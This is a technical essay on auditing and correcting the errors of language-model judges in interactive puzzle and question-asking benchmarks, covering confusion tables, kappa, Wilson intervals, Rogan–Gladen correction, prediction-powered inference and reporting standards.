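A judge's accuracy can vary widely between question sets. Llama-3.1-405B scored 96% on the AR-Bench questions but 81.8% on TurtleBench. On an English translation of TurtleBench, its score rose to 87.0%, while GPT-4o's fell to 79.6%. A designer should therefore test a judge in the language of the puzzles.

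None of these checks used a leading model of 2026 as the answering judge. The closest evidence is from *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of human-written puzzles in which three recent models (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) marked the same 1,540 final answers. Each pair of judges agreed on 95.3% to 96.9% of the answers. The paper concludes that judge quality has plateaued at Claude Opus 4.8, but this agreement measures only reliability, not accuracy.

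### What judges get wrong

Some errors occur because the judge has to combine two facts. In "Repaying Kindness with Enmity", the TurtleSoup-Bench puzzle about the coworkers stranded in the desert, the judge denied that the broken promise had directly caused harm. Zhou and colleagues say it missed the causal link between the promise and the deaths, although the solution contains both.

The word "directly" in the question may have contributed to the judge's answer. In the solution, the narrator's boss obstructs the rescue, so a judge could decide that the boss or the desert harmed the coworkers directly and the broken promise only indirectly. An auditor could test this by asking the question again without it. If the answer changes to "yes", the prompt needs a definition of direct causes. If it doesn't, the judge has probably missed the connection between the broken promise and the harm.

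OpenAI's o1-preview made the opposite mistake with the absent-minded schoolchild, reading too much into one word. Its explanation also mentioned the mother's urging, which doesn't show that the child dislikes school either.

Many of o1-preview's errors may have been unstable. Yu and colleagues gave the model 65 guesses with a request for reasons, and they describe 29 as correct on re-evaluation. This suggests that the model had misjudged all 65 the first time, in which case nearly half of the errors disappeared the second time. The model ran at its default temperature of 1, which users couldn't change.

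Other errors occur when the judge has to rely on general knowledge. In AFFORDANCE20Q, Qwen3-14B's accuracy ranged from 84.8% to 98.0% across four types of property. Jiang and colleagues found that most of its errors were on questions comparing the object's size with that of something else, such as a shoebox. The object's list of properties doesn't directly answer such questions, so the judge has to estimate. Adding approximate dimensions to the list would probably help more than using a better model.

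A judge that matches questions to a list can accept a match that is only close. This was the main type of error in the medical task in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*. For example, a judge matched a question about the type of hair loss to an item about how long it had lasted. Huang and colleagues considered both a match and "not sure" reasonable in the borderline cases.

Research on grading judges suggests that ambiguous items cause most of the errors. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), the model GLM-5.3 was right on 96.7% of all items but on only 62.3% of the ambiguous ones, which accounted for 106 of its 121 errors. Adding long in-context guidance to the basic prompt raised the judges' accuracy on ambiguous items from 61.8% to 66.3% but lowered it on a clearer group of items from 98.1% to 93.6%, and overall accuracy fell slightly. A designer who adds borderline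 examples to a judge's prompt should therefore recheck its accuracy on clearer items.

### Weaker judges for stronger players

Chen and colleagues argue that a judge can be weaker than the player because it has the answer, provided someone first verifies that it can compare explanations reliably. Their results partly support this. WizardLM-2 was a fairly accurate judge, although as a player it solved 35.5% of the puzzles, compared with 41.7% for GPT-4.

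Llama3-70B, the other judge tested, also had the answer, but its agreement with people on intermediate questions fell from 80% on easy puzzles to 71% on hard ones, while WizardLM-2's rose from 84% to 90%. The two models were almost equally good at solving the puzzles themselves (Llama3-70B solved 34.5%), so a model's skill at solving puzzles is a poor guide to its accuracy as a judge.

LatEval provides more direct evidence against the argument. GPT-3.5 answered 94.5% of its own questions correctly but only 89.8% of GPT-4's, so its error rate almost doubled with the stronger player. GPT-4 was about equally accurate for both players, at 96.8% on GPT-3.5's questions and 98.4% on its own. Stronger players may ask questions that depend on finer distinctions, or GPT-3.5 may have found questions in its own style easier to answer. In either case, a designer who wants to use a cheap judge should test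 it on questions from both the strongest and weakest players.

The argument is also more convincing for stories than for mathematics. The solution to a situation puzzle contains most of what the judge needs, but a reference derivation follows only one route to the answer. If a strong player asks about a lemma from another route, the judge has to work out whether the lemma is true, which can be as hard as solving the problem.

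Larger models and models built for reasoning aren't always better judges. In AR-Bench, Zhou and colleagues found that QwQ-32B judged more accurately than Llama-3.1-405B and cost less to run. In TurtleBench, o1-preview scored 84.4%, below GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1-mini came last.

The best way to choose a judge model is to run several candidates on the same labelled questions. Small differences in accuracy shouldn't decide the choice. The two best candidates in AFFORDANCE20Q were only about six questions apart out of 300, so cost or the availability of a fixed version could reasonably decide between them.

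### When one model is both judge and player

In TurtleSoup-Bench, each model judges its own games. Zhou and colleagues chose this design to test reasoning and comprehension together, but it makes the two impossible to separate. Suppose that the score of player p with judge j is

$$S_{pj}=\mu+a_p+b_j+g_{pj}$$

where μ is the average score, a_p is the player's skill, b_j is the judge's effect on all players, and g_pj is any extra effect of that particular pairing. If models 1 and 2 each judge themselves, the difference between their scores is

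$$S_{11}-S_{22}=(a_1-a_2)+(b_1-b_2)+(g_{11}-g_{22})$$

Model 1 could lead because it asks better questions, gives more accurate replies, or works well with itself. If both players have the same judge, the judge's effect, b_j, cancels out, leaving only the difference in skill and the pairing effects.

This affects how to interpret several of the benchmark's results. Llama-3-8B scored between 5 and 13 out of 100 in most genres, and nobody can tell how much of that was due to its own wrong replies. Nearly all the models also scored lower in English than in Chinese, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to cultural differences and translation. But the judge also had to work in English, and in TurtleBench, translation into English reduced DeepSeek-V2.5's accuracy as a judge from 79.8% to 68.4%. Less accurate judging could therefore explain part of the lower English scores.

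A designer can separate playing ability from judging ability for six models by running all six as players with one fixed judge, then all six as judges with one fixed player. The two sets of six share one pairing, so this takes 11 pairings instead of 6.

A milder version of the problem arises when a fixed judge is also one of the players. In the mathematics task of *Interactive Benchmarks*, Grok-4.1-fast was both the judge and the best player. It solved 76.9% of the problems, two more problems than GPT-5-mini. Yue and colleagues reran the puzzles and the mathematics with other judges but without Grok as a player, so the reruns can't show whether Grok benefited from judging itself.

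Evidence from other evaluations suggests that any benefit is small. Puzzling-Bench found that judges didn't favour their own model family when the reference answers were clean. With an earlier set of fragmentary references, Claude Opus 4.8 had given its own family a bonus of 1.4 points. The paper attributes this to gaps in the references, which leave the judge room for preference. This is another reason to write complete solutions.

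In AFFORDANCE20Q, Qwen3-14B solved 27.3% of the games when it was also the judge and 24.7% when GPT-5 was the judge. When it played using a set of rules that Jiang and colleagues had designed, it solved 32.9% with itself as judge and 34.5% with GPT-5. Each figure comes from 1,009 games, so differences of this size could be due to chance. The simplest precaution is still to choose a judge from a model family that has no players in the comparison.

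### One judge version for every player

Every player in a comparison should have the same judge, because judges differ in how strict they are. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), which grades work on office tasks, found that stronger judges generally gave lower scores, and it warns against mixing scores from different judges in one leaderboard. In Yue and colleagues' web-page task, Grok-4.1-fast's score fell from 57.22 to 31.28 when they replaced the models that described the target page and judged the result.

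The name of a commercial model doesn't identify a judge precisely, because the company can update the model behind it. Yu and colleagues list dated versions, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, but a company can withdraw those too. AR-Bench, by Zhou and colleagues, therefore uses an open-weight judge, which other researchers can keep running. A designer who has to replace a judge should audit the new one and rerun some of the earlier players before adding new scores to the old table.

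Using one judge removes b_j from the comparison but not g_pj. A judge that misreads one player's style will do so in every episode, so adding more puzzles doesn't remove the error. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows algebraically that this kind of interaction caps the reliability of any test with a single judge. In its data, for a moderate target reliability of 0.75, two judges on 30 items were as informative as one judge on 77.

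Those figures come from grading judges, which can all mark the same output. Each additional answering judge requires new episodes, but two judges on 30 puzzles still need only 60 episodes per player, fewer than 77. The second judge should also be good. Three of the paper's four sets of items could reach conventional reliability when the possible judges were six current models, but none could when older and weaker judges were added.

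### Sampling and annotating replies

An audit should begin with a count of each label, because a software error can make a judge look bad or a player look perfect. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that a judge appeared to return 190 "correct" verdicts, 10 "retracted" and no "incorrect" ones for a very small model. The software had searched each verdict for the word "correct" and found it inside "incorrect". The team noticed because they had read wrong answers in the transcripts. They could regrade those transcripts within minutes, but the same bug in a judge that answers the player during an episode would require running new episodes.

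To estimate the overall error rate, the auditor can draw 300 replies at random from all the scored episodes. This sample will contain few examples of a rare label, such as about three "dunno" replies if they make up 1% of the total. The auditor should therefore add replies until there are at least 30 for each label and each player, and use the added ones only to estimate the separate error rates for labels and players.

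A second judge model can help to find errors. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), human annotators disagreed about 27% of the answers on which two judge models disagreed, 8.4 times the rate for the other answers. If the auditor samples these replies more heavily, they have to weight the results. Suppose two models disagree on 6% of replies, and the auditor checks 200 of these and 200 of the rest. If the judge is wrong on 30% of the disputed replies and 1% of the others, its overall error rate is

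$$0.06\times30\%+0.94\times1\%\approx2.7\%$$

The unweighted rate in the sample would be 15.5%.

Two people should independently label every sampled question. They should see the solution and whatever else the judge saw, but not the judge's reply or the player's name. After recording how often they agree, they can discuss the differences and settle on a final label.

One annotator isn't enough to measure a judge's accuracy, because the apparent error rate can depend on who the annotator is. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), two people and the judge, GPT-4o, each marked 235 answers as correct or incorrect. GPT-4o agreed with one person on 90.2% of the answers and with the other on 86.0%. The two people agreed with each other on 95.7%, so they differed on 10 answers. These percentages imply that GPT-4o sided with the first person on all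 10 and contradicted both people on 23 others, which are its clearest errors.

### The confusion table and Cohen's kappa

A *confusion table* compares the judge's labels with the final human labels. Here is an invented one for 300 replies:

| Judge's reply | Human: yes | Human: no | Human: irrelevant | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| yes | 73 | 1 | 0 | 74 |
| no | 2 | 208 | 5 | 215 |
| irrelevant | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
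| Total | 75 | 210 | 15 | 300 |

The judge answered 291 of the 300 questions correctly, an error rate of 3%. But it answered "no" to 5 of the 15 questions whose correct answer was "irrelevant". The designer can correct this by clarifying one rule in the prompt, but wouldn't have known to do so from the overall error rate alone.

Cohen's kappa (κ) combines the observed agreement P_o and the chance agreement P_e in the same way as Fleiss' kappa, but it keeps the two raters' label shares separate. If p_j is the share of label j in the judge's replies and q_j is its share in the human labels, the chance agreement is

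$$P_e=\sum_j p_jq_j$$

In the example, P_o is 0.97 and

$$P_e=\frac{74\times75+215\times210+11\times15}{300^2}\approx0.565,\qquad\kappa\approx\frac{0.97-0.565}{1-0.565}\approx0.93$$

The kappa between two human annotators is a useful benchmark for the kappa between a judge and humans. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a grading judge and human annotators both accepted 61.2% of answers to legal questions and both rejected 27.1%. The judge rejected another 10.8% that the annotators accepted, and accepted 0.9% that they rejected. This is 88.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.74, compared with 0.88 between two people. In nearly all the disagreements the judge was too strict, and it tended to reject answers that were consistent with the facts but not specific enough. Kappa alone doesn't show the direction of the errors, because a judge that was too lenient could also have had a kappa of 0.74.

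### How precise 300 annotations are

Nine errors in 300 replies give an observed rate of 3%, but the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower. The *Wilson interval*, a standard range for a proportion, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

If a judge gets 3% of 300 audited replies wrong, the 95% Wilson interval for its error rate runs from 1.6% to 5.6%. An audit of this size can distinguish a good judge from one that is wrong 10% of the time, but it can't show that a judge with a 3% error rate is better than one with 4%. Estimating a 3% error rate to within about one percentage point takes roughly 1,100 replies.

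The formula assumes that the errors are independent. Errors in the same puzzle often share a cause, such as a gap in the solution, and this makes the real interval wider. If the sample has m replies from each puzzle and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the effective sample size is the number of replies divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With six replies from each of 50 puzzles and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 replies are equivalent to only 200 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 1.4% to 6.4%. Spreading the sample over more puzzles is therefore better than annotating a few complete episodes.

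## How judge errors change the scores, and how to correct for them

An audit measures how often the judge's replies are wrong, but a benchmark publishes one score per player. A wrong reply about a minor detail may not affect that score, while a wrong reply to the central question can make the player fail the puzzle.

### How errors accumulate

Independent errors at a rate of 3% affect 46% of episodes with 20 replies, and a rate of 10% affects 88%. The number of wrong replies per episode also differs:

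| Wrong replies out of 20 | Error rate 3% | Error rate 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54% | 12% |
| One | 34% | 27% |
| Two | 10% | 29% |
| Three or more | 2% | 32% |

When the judge gets 3% of its replies wrong, most of the affected episodes contain only one wrong reply, which a careful player may recover from. At an error rate of 10%, nearly a third of all episodes contain three or more wrong replies.

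Errors also reduce how much the player learns from the correct replies, because it can't tell which ones to trust. If a yes-or-no reply is wrong with probability ε, whichever answer is correct, it carries at most

$$1-H(\varepsilon)=1+\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)\text{ bits}$$

Each answer carries at most 0.81 bits of information if the judge gets 3% of its answers wrong, and 0.53 bits if it gets 10% wrong. At the 3% error rate, the player loses 19% of the information, compared with only 3% if the judge left those replies blank. Over 20 questions, the maximum falls from 20 bits to 16.1, enough to single out one item from about 70,000 instead of a million. At the 10% error rate, it falls to 10.6 bits, or one item from about 1,600. Real players do worse than these theoretical limits.

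### Twenty questions with lies

Since the 1960s, mathematicians have studied how a questioner can recover from wrong answers. In the *Rényi–Ulam game*, the responder thinks of a whole number from 1 to a million, and the questioner tries to find it with yes-or-no questions. The questioner needs 20 questions if the responder never lies, and 25 if the responder may lie once. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a short proof of the second number, which was already known.

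The lower limit comes from counting. With q questions there are 2^q possible sequences of answers. Each number accounts for q + 1 of them, one without a lie and one for each question on which the responder could lie. To tell n numbers apart, the questioner therefore needs

$$n(q+1)\le 2^q$$

With 24 questions, n can be at most 671,088, so a million numbers require at least 25 questions. By the same counting, allowing two lies would require at least 29.

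To find the number in 25 questions, the questioner first asks for its 20 binary digits. One candidate then fits all the answers, and 20 others fit all but one. The questioner next asks whether the number is in a group containing the best candidate and about half of the others. If the answer is "no", one answer has been a lie whichever remaining candidate is correct, so all later answers must be true and four ordinary questions are enough. If it is "yes", the questioner repeats the step with a smaller group. By comparison, asking every question twice, and a third time if the two answers disagree, could take 41 questions.

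A player limited to 20 questions can single out one number from about a million if every answer is correct, but from only about 50,000 if one answer may be wrong.

Players in a situation puzzle have a harder task than players in the Rényi–Ulam game, because nobody tells them how many replies may be wrong and they can't divide the possible explanations in half. Repeating a question exposes the lie in the Rényi–Ulam game, but a judge tends to repeat its errors, so the player has to ask a different question about the same fact. In the Ah Xing puzzle, if the judge wrongly answers "no" when asked whether the child took Ah Xing for something he is not, the player could ask whether the child thought Ah Xing went to the school.

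### Errors tied to particular puzzles

An overall error rate of 3% can also come from errors concentrated in a few puzzles. Suppose the judge makes no errors on 90% of the puzzles but gets 30% of its replies wrong on the other 10%. Only about 10% of episodes then contain a wrong reply, instead of 46%. But those episodes contain six wrong replies on average, and the player has little chance of recovering.

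Judge errors that recur across runs do more lasting damage to a benchmark than random ones. Random errors fall on different puzzles in each run, so running every puzzle several times evens out their effect on players' scores. But a gap in a puzzle's solution can mislead every player in every run. The scores then look stable, and their spread doesn't reveal the error.

Defective puzzles also shrink the score differences between players. If the judge makes 5 of 46 puzzles impossible to solve, a player that would solve 60% of working puzzles scores 53.5%, and one that would solve 20% scores 17.8%. The gap falls from 40 percentage points to 35.7. An auditor can find these puzzles by grouping the judge's errors by puzzle, and the designer can then repair or remove them.

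### The judge ablations in *Interactive Benchmarks*

The most direct way to see how much a score depends on the judge is a judge ablation, which reruns the evaluation with a different judge and everything else unchanged. Yue and colleagues did this for all three of their judged tasks. In the web-page task, the scores were:

| Player | Qwen-VL-Max, main run | Qwen-VL-Max, ablation | Gemini-2.5-flash |
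| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 57.62 | 58.06 | 42.20 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 57.12 | 57.22 | 31.28 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 53.72 | 54.50 | 30.84 |
| Qwen3-max | 51.35 | 52.64 | 30.40 |

A third judge, GPT-4.1-mini, lowered every player's score moderately (GPT-5-mini's fell to 51.64).

The players rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between their scores vary. With Qwen-VL-Max, GPT-5-mini leads Grok-4.1-fast by less than a point. With Gemini-2.5-flash, GPT-5-mini leads by 11 points, and the other three are within a point of each other. Someone who saw only the last column would conclude that GPT-5-mini is much better than the rest.

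The drop of nearly 26 points for Grok-4.1-fast can't be attributed to the judge's answers alone, because the replaced models also wrote the initial description of the page and scored the final result. A stricter final scorer could explain most of the drop. To isolate the effect of the answers, the designer would have to replace only the model that answers the player's questions. Yue and colleagues call Qwen-VL-Max the strongest judge configuration because it gives the highest scores, but a lenient judge would also do that.

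In mathematics, they replaced only the judge and tested three players:

| Player | Accuracy across judges | Problems solved, out of 52 | Average questions when solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-3-flash | 59.6% to 69.2% | 31 to 36 | 7.3 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 34.6% to 48.1% | 18 to 25 | 11.3 to 13.9 |
| Kimi-k2 | 32.7% to 38.5% | 17 to 20 | 7.8 to 10.8 |

DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 48.1% in the main experiment, the top of its range, and led Kimi-k2 by 13.5 points. Their ranges overlap, so the size of this lead, and possibly its direction, depends on the judge.

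Four players attempted the situation puzzles with several judges. Their success rates changed with the judge, but weaker players "rarely" overtook stronger ones, which suggests that they sometimes did.

### Is the ranking stable?

The results support Yue and colleagues' claim of a broadly stable ranking when the gaps are large. In mathematics, Gemini-3-flash's worst result (31 problems) is above DeepSeek-v3.2's best (25).

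For smaller gaps, the samples are too small to test the claim. The standard error of a success rate p on n puzzles is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.304\times0.696}{46}}\approx0.068$$

for Gemini-3-flash's 30.4% on the 46 situation puzzles. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 19% to 45%. For GPT-5-mini, which came second with 17.4%, it runs from 9% to 31%, so the order of the top two is uncertain even with a perfect judge.

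A fairer comparison accounts for both players having faced the same puzzles, so its result depends on which puzzles each one solved. Gemini-3-flash solved 14 and GPT-5-mini solved 8. If GPT-5-mini solved only puzzles that Gemini-3-flash also solved, they differ on six puzzles, all in Gemini-3-flash's favour. Two equally good players would produce a split that one-sided about 3% of the time. If they solved no puzzles in common, the split is 14 to 8, and equally good players would produce one at least as uneven about 29% of the time. Benchmarks should therefore publish each player's result on every puzzle.

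The standard error for the 52 mathematics problems is similar, at 6.9 points for a score of 48.1%. Some of the 13.5-point range between DeepSeek-v3.2's best and worst results with different judges could be ordinary variation between runs. A judge ablation should include at least one rerun with the original judge to measure this variation. The web-page results appear to include such a rerun by accident, because the main experiment and the ablation give slightly different scores for the same judge. The differences range from 0.1 to 1.3 points, so GPT-5-mini's half-point lead in the main run means little. A drop of 26 points is far too large to be this kind of variation. The 50 pages also differ in difficulty. If page scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, for example, their average would have a standard error of 2.1 points.

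Theory gives a reason to expect stable rankings in some of these tasks. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that when answers are only correct or incorrect, even a weak judge's verdicts are enough to recover the true ranking, though not the true scores. This requires unlimited data and a judge that has the same error rates for every player and doesn't tend to reverse the labels. With three or more score levels, the same assumptions don't guarantee the ranking. The puzzles and mathematics problems have two outcomes, but the web-page score is the sum of five partial scores. The proof also covers only judges that grade finished answers, whereas an answering judge influences what the player submits.

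A benchmark can show this uncertainty by reporting a range of ranks for each player. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) computes each range from the pairs of players whose order is statistically clear. If the only clear result among the six puzzle players were that Gemini-3-flash beats Qwen3-max, the range would be 1 to 5 for Gemini-3-flash, 2 to 6 for Qwen3-max, and 1 to 6 for each of the others.

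### Correcting for errors in the final-answer check

If the final-answer check is the only source of error, a short formula can correct the score. It needs the judge's *sensitivity* q₁, the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its *specificity* q₀, the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. If θ is the true success rate, the judge accepts a share

$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

of the answers. Solving for θ gives

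$$\theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

The statisticians Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models used as grading judges.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 and accepts 30% of the answers. The corrected score is (0.30 − 0.02) / 0.88, or 31.8%. In 1,000 episodes, the player gave about 318 correct answers and 682 wrong ones, and the judge accepted about 286 of the correct answers and 14 of the wrong ones.

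With these error rates, the judge overstates true scores below 16.7% and understates those above it, so the correction can lower or raise a score. Qwen3-max's observed score of 4.3%, for example, would fall to 2.7%.

The error rates come from a sample of answers that people have labelled, so they are uncertain too. If that sample contains m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers, and n is the number of puzzles, the approximate variance of the corrected score is

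$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

The correction moves the score by only 1.8 points, while the standard error is 7.8 points with 46 puzzles and 100 labelled answers of each kind. About 96% of the variance comes from the small number of puzzles, so adding puzzles would improve the estimate far more than labelling more answers. With 1,000 puzzles, the standard error would be 2.3 points, and nearly half of the variance would come from the labelled sample.

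Lee and colleagues slightly adjust this formula for small samples. They tested the interval in simulations with a much worse judge (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7), using 1,000 test answers and 200 labelled ones. The corrected interval contained the true score about 95% of the time, while the interval around the raw score almost never did.

They also ask when people should grade a sample of the answers themselves instead of using a judge. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, using the judge can give a more precise estimate only if both are above about 0.85. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chat answers, was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough. These results assume an unlimited supply of answers for the judge to grade. On a benchmark with only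 46 puzzles, people can check every answer, so no correction is needed.

The annotators' labels can also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the measured error rates then show how often the judge disagrees with the annotators, not how often it is wrong. If annotators mislabel 2% of answers, a perfect judge will appear wrong 2% of the time.

### Why the correction fails with repeated submissions

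The correction assumes one verdict per episode. In *Interactive Benchmarks*, the player can submit again after each rejection, and the judge may mistakenly accept any wrong submission. If the judge accepts 2% of wrong submissions, the chance that it accepts at least one of five is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. With 20 wrong submissions, it is 33%.

A player that guesses more can appear better even after the correction. For example, suppose two players never find the right explanation. One submits once per episode and gets an observed score of 2%, which the formula correctly reduces to 0. The other submits up to five times per episode and gets 9.6%, which the formula reduces only to 8.6%.

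Repeated submissions also change the sensitivity. If the judge wrongly rejects a correct explanation, the player may reword it and succeed on the next turn, or it may abandon the right idea. Both error rates therefore depend on the player's behaviour, so the same pair of rates can't correct every player's score.

The simplest solution is for a person to check every accepted submission, of which there are at most 46 per player. This removes undeserved passes. Checking the rejected submissions as well finds correct answers that the judge missed. If that is too much work, the designer can measure sensitivity and specificity for whole episodes, separately for each player. The report should at least include the average number of wrong submissions per episode.

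### When the judge is less accurate for some players

Even with one submission, the correction fails if the judge is less accurate for one player than for the sample used to measure its error rates. Ameur and colleagues derive the resulting bias. If q₁* and q₀* are the judge's true sensitivity and specificity for a particular player, the corrected score is off by

$$\frac{\theta(q_1^*-q_1)+(1-\theta)(q_0-q_0^*)}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

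Suppose the player with a true score of 31.8% writes long explanations, and the judge recognises only 80% of that player's correct answers instead of 90%. The player's corrected score would be 28.2%, 3.6 points too low.

Differences in accuracy can be much larger. In an earlier analysis cited by Ameur and colleagues, three judges of web-browsing agents recognised 84% to 88% of the successes in the shortest third of the runs but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. Long runs could also involve harder tasks, so length may not be the cause. The judge of a situation puzzle compares a short text with a written solution, so its accuracy probably varies less.

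*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can make the comparison between them worse. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

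The judge was very poor in this case. The correction divides by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, and a small denominator magnifies every mismatch. A judge with rates of 0.90 and 0.98 has a denominator of 0.88, so it adds little to the bias. Fiedler recommends reporting the denominator for each model, along with the difference between models and its interval.

Sometimes the failure is obvious, as in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), where 30 of 35 corrected accuracy figures were above 100%. In the puzzle example, a player with no accepted answers would get a corrected score of −2.3%, which is close enough to zero to be sampling error. But results far outside the possible range mean that the error rates don't fit the data.

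### Correcting with a random sample of each player's answers

A safer method is to have people label a random sample of each player's answers. Suppose the judge accepts 300 of a player's 1,000 final answers, one per episode, and people check a random 100 of the 1,000. They find four correct answers that the judge rejected and one wrong answer that it accepted, so the judge undercounted by three in the sample. Each checked answer represents ten, so the estimate rises by 30, from 300 to 330, or 33%. This is a simple form of *prediction-powered inference*. It doesn't require the judge to be equally accurate for all players, because the judge's errors are measured separately for each player.

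Ameur and colleagues use a more general version in which people can check some kinds of answers more often than others, as long as they choose at random with known probabilities. If Yᵢ is the human label, mᵢ a prediction of it from the judge's verdict and other data, Rᵢ is 1 for checked answers and 0 for the rest, and φᵢ is the probability of checking, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m_i+\frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}(Y_i-m_i)\right]$$

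A bad prediction makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, the researchers made the judge's accuracy differ between types of run, which is a hard test for a correction that uses one pair of error rates. That correction was off by up to 24.5 points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 trials. Random checks kept the average error of every agent's score below 0.3 points.

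They also tried estimating the judge's accuracy separately for 48 types of run, but this takes too many labels to be practical for a small benchmark. With 600 labels, only 21% of the runs being scored belonged to a type with enough labels, and even with 4,800, only about 80% did.

Prediction-powered inference has limits too. In Fiedler's biology comparison, it put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, the right direction but about three times the true difference. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels, and the accompanying software applies the correction only to at least 50 judged items, slightly more than the 46 puzzles. Good agreement between judge and humans isn't a substitute for a correction, because in Arawjo's simulations of two-outcome verdicts, a higher Cohen's kappa reduced false findings of a difference between systems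 but didn't eliminate them.

The confidence interval has to reflect how the data are grouped. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the Rogan–Gladen correction, with a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, to estimate how often reviewers' comments on scientific papers were similar. Comments on the same paper are related, so the team calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing random sets of whole papers, varying the error rates each time. An interactive evaluation would draw whole puzzles in the same way. But Arawjo found that most such *bootstrap* intervals were too narrow with fewer than 100 items, and recommends the Wilson interval for a simple success rate.

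Some evaluations only need a pass or fail decision, such as whether a model's failure rate is below 25%. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) move the pass mark to allow for the judge's error rates and for the uncertainty in measuring them. Their test was much less likely to pass a good model when they estimated the error rates from 100 human labels than when they knew the rates exactly.

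### Wrong replies to questions

All of these methods correct verdicts on answers that already exist, so they can't undo the effect of a wrong reply to a question.

A designer can estimate how judge errors affect the score by deliberately adding more of them. Suppose a player scores 30% with a judge that is wrong 3% of the time. The software then changes another 3% of the replies at random, and the score falls to 27%. If the effect is proportional to the error rate, the player would score about 33% with a perfect judge. Measuring that three-point difference with a standard error of one point would take about 4,200 episodes for each version of the judge. Adding more errors, such as 10% and 20%, requires fewer episodes but makes the extrapolation less certain. Random changes also can't reproduce errors that come from a gap in one puzzle's solution.

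For a small benchmark, having people check the judge's replies in a sample of failed episodes is more practical. When they find a serious error, the designer corrects the reply, restarts the episode from that turn and counts how many failures become successes. The designer should also restart some failed episodes that had no errors for comparison, because a second attempt will sometimes succeed by luck.

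### What to report

Fiedler and Yang and colleagues both propose reporting standards for grading judges. Most of their items also apply to an answering judge, which needs a few more because its replies influence the player:

| Item | What the report should state |
| --- | --- |
| Judge version | The exact model and date, temperature, reasoning setting and dates of the runs |
| Prompt | The full text for answering and for checking final answers, and whether the judge sees earlier turns |
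| Invalid replies | How many there were, and what the software did with them |
| Error rate by label | A confusion table for the replies, the number of replies checked, the agreement between annotators, and the error rate for each player |
| Final-answer check | Sensitivity and specificity, the number of labelled answers, and the average number of wrong submissions per player |
| Judge ablation | Every player's score with at least one other judge, and with a plain rerun of the original judge |
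| Scores | Raw and corrected scores, the correction method, and the results for each puzzle |
| Intervals | The interval for each score and for differences between players, and which sources of uncertainty it includes |

If the judge's error rates differ clearly between players, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result. The report could then say that two players are too close to rank.
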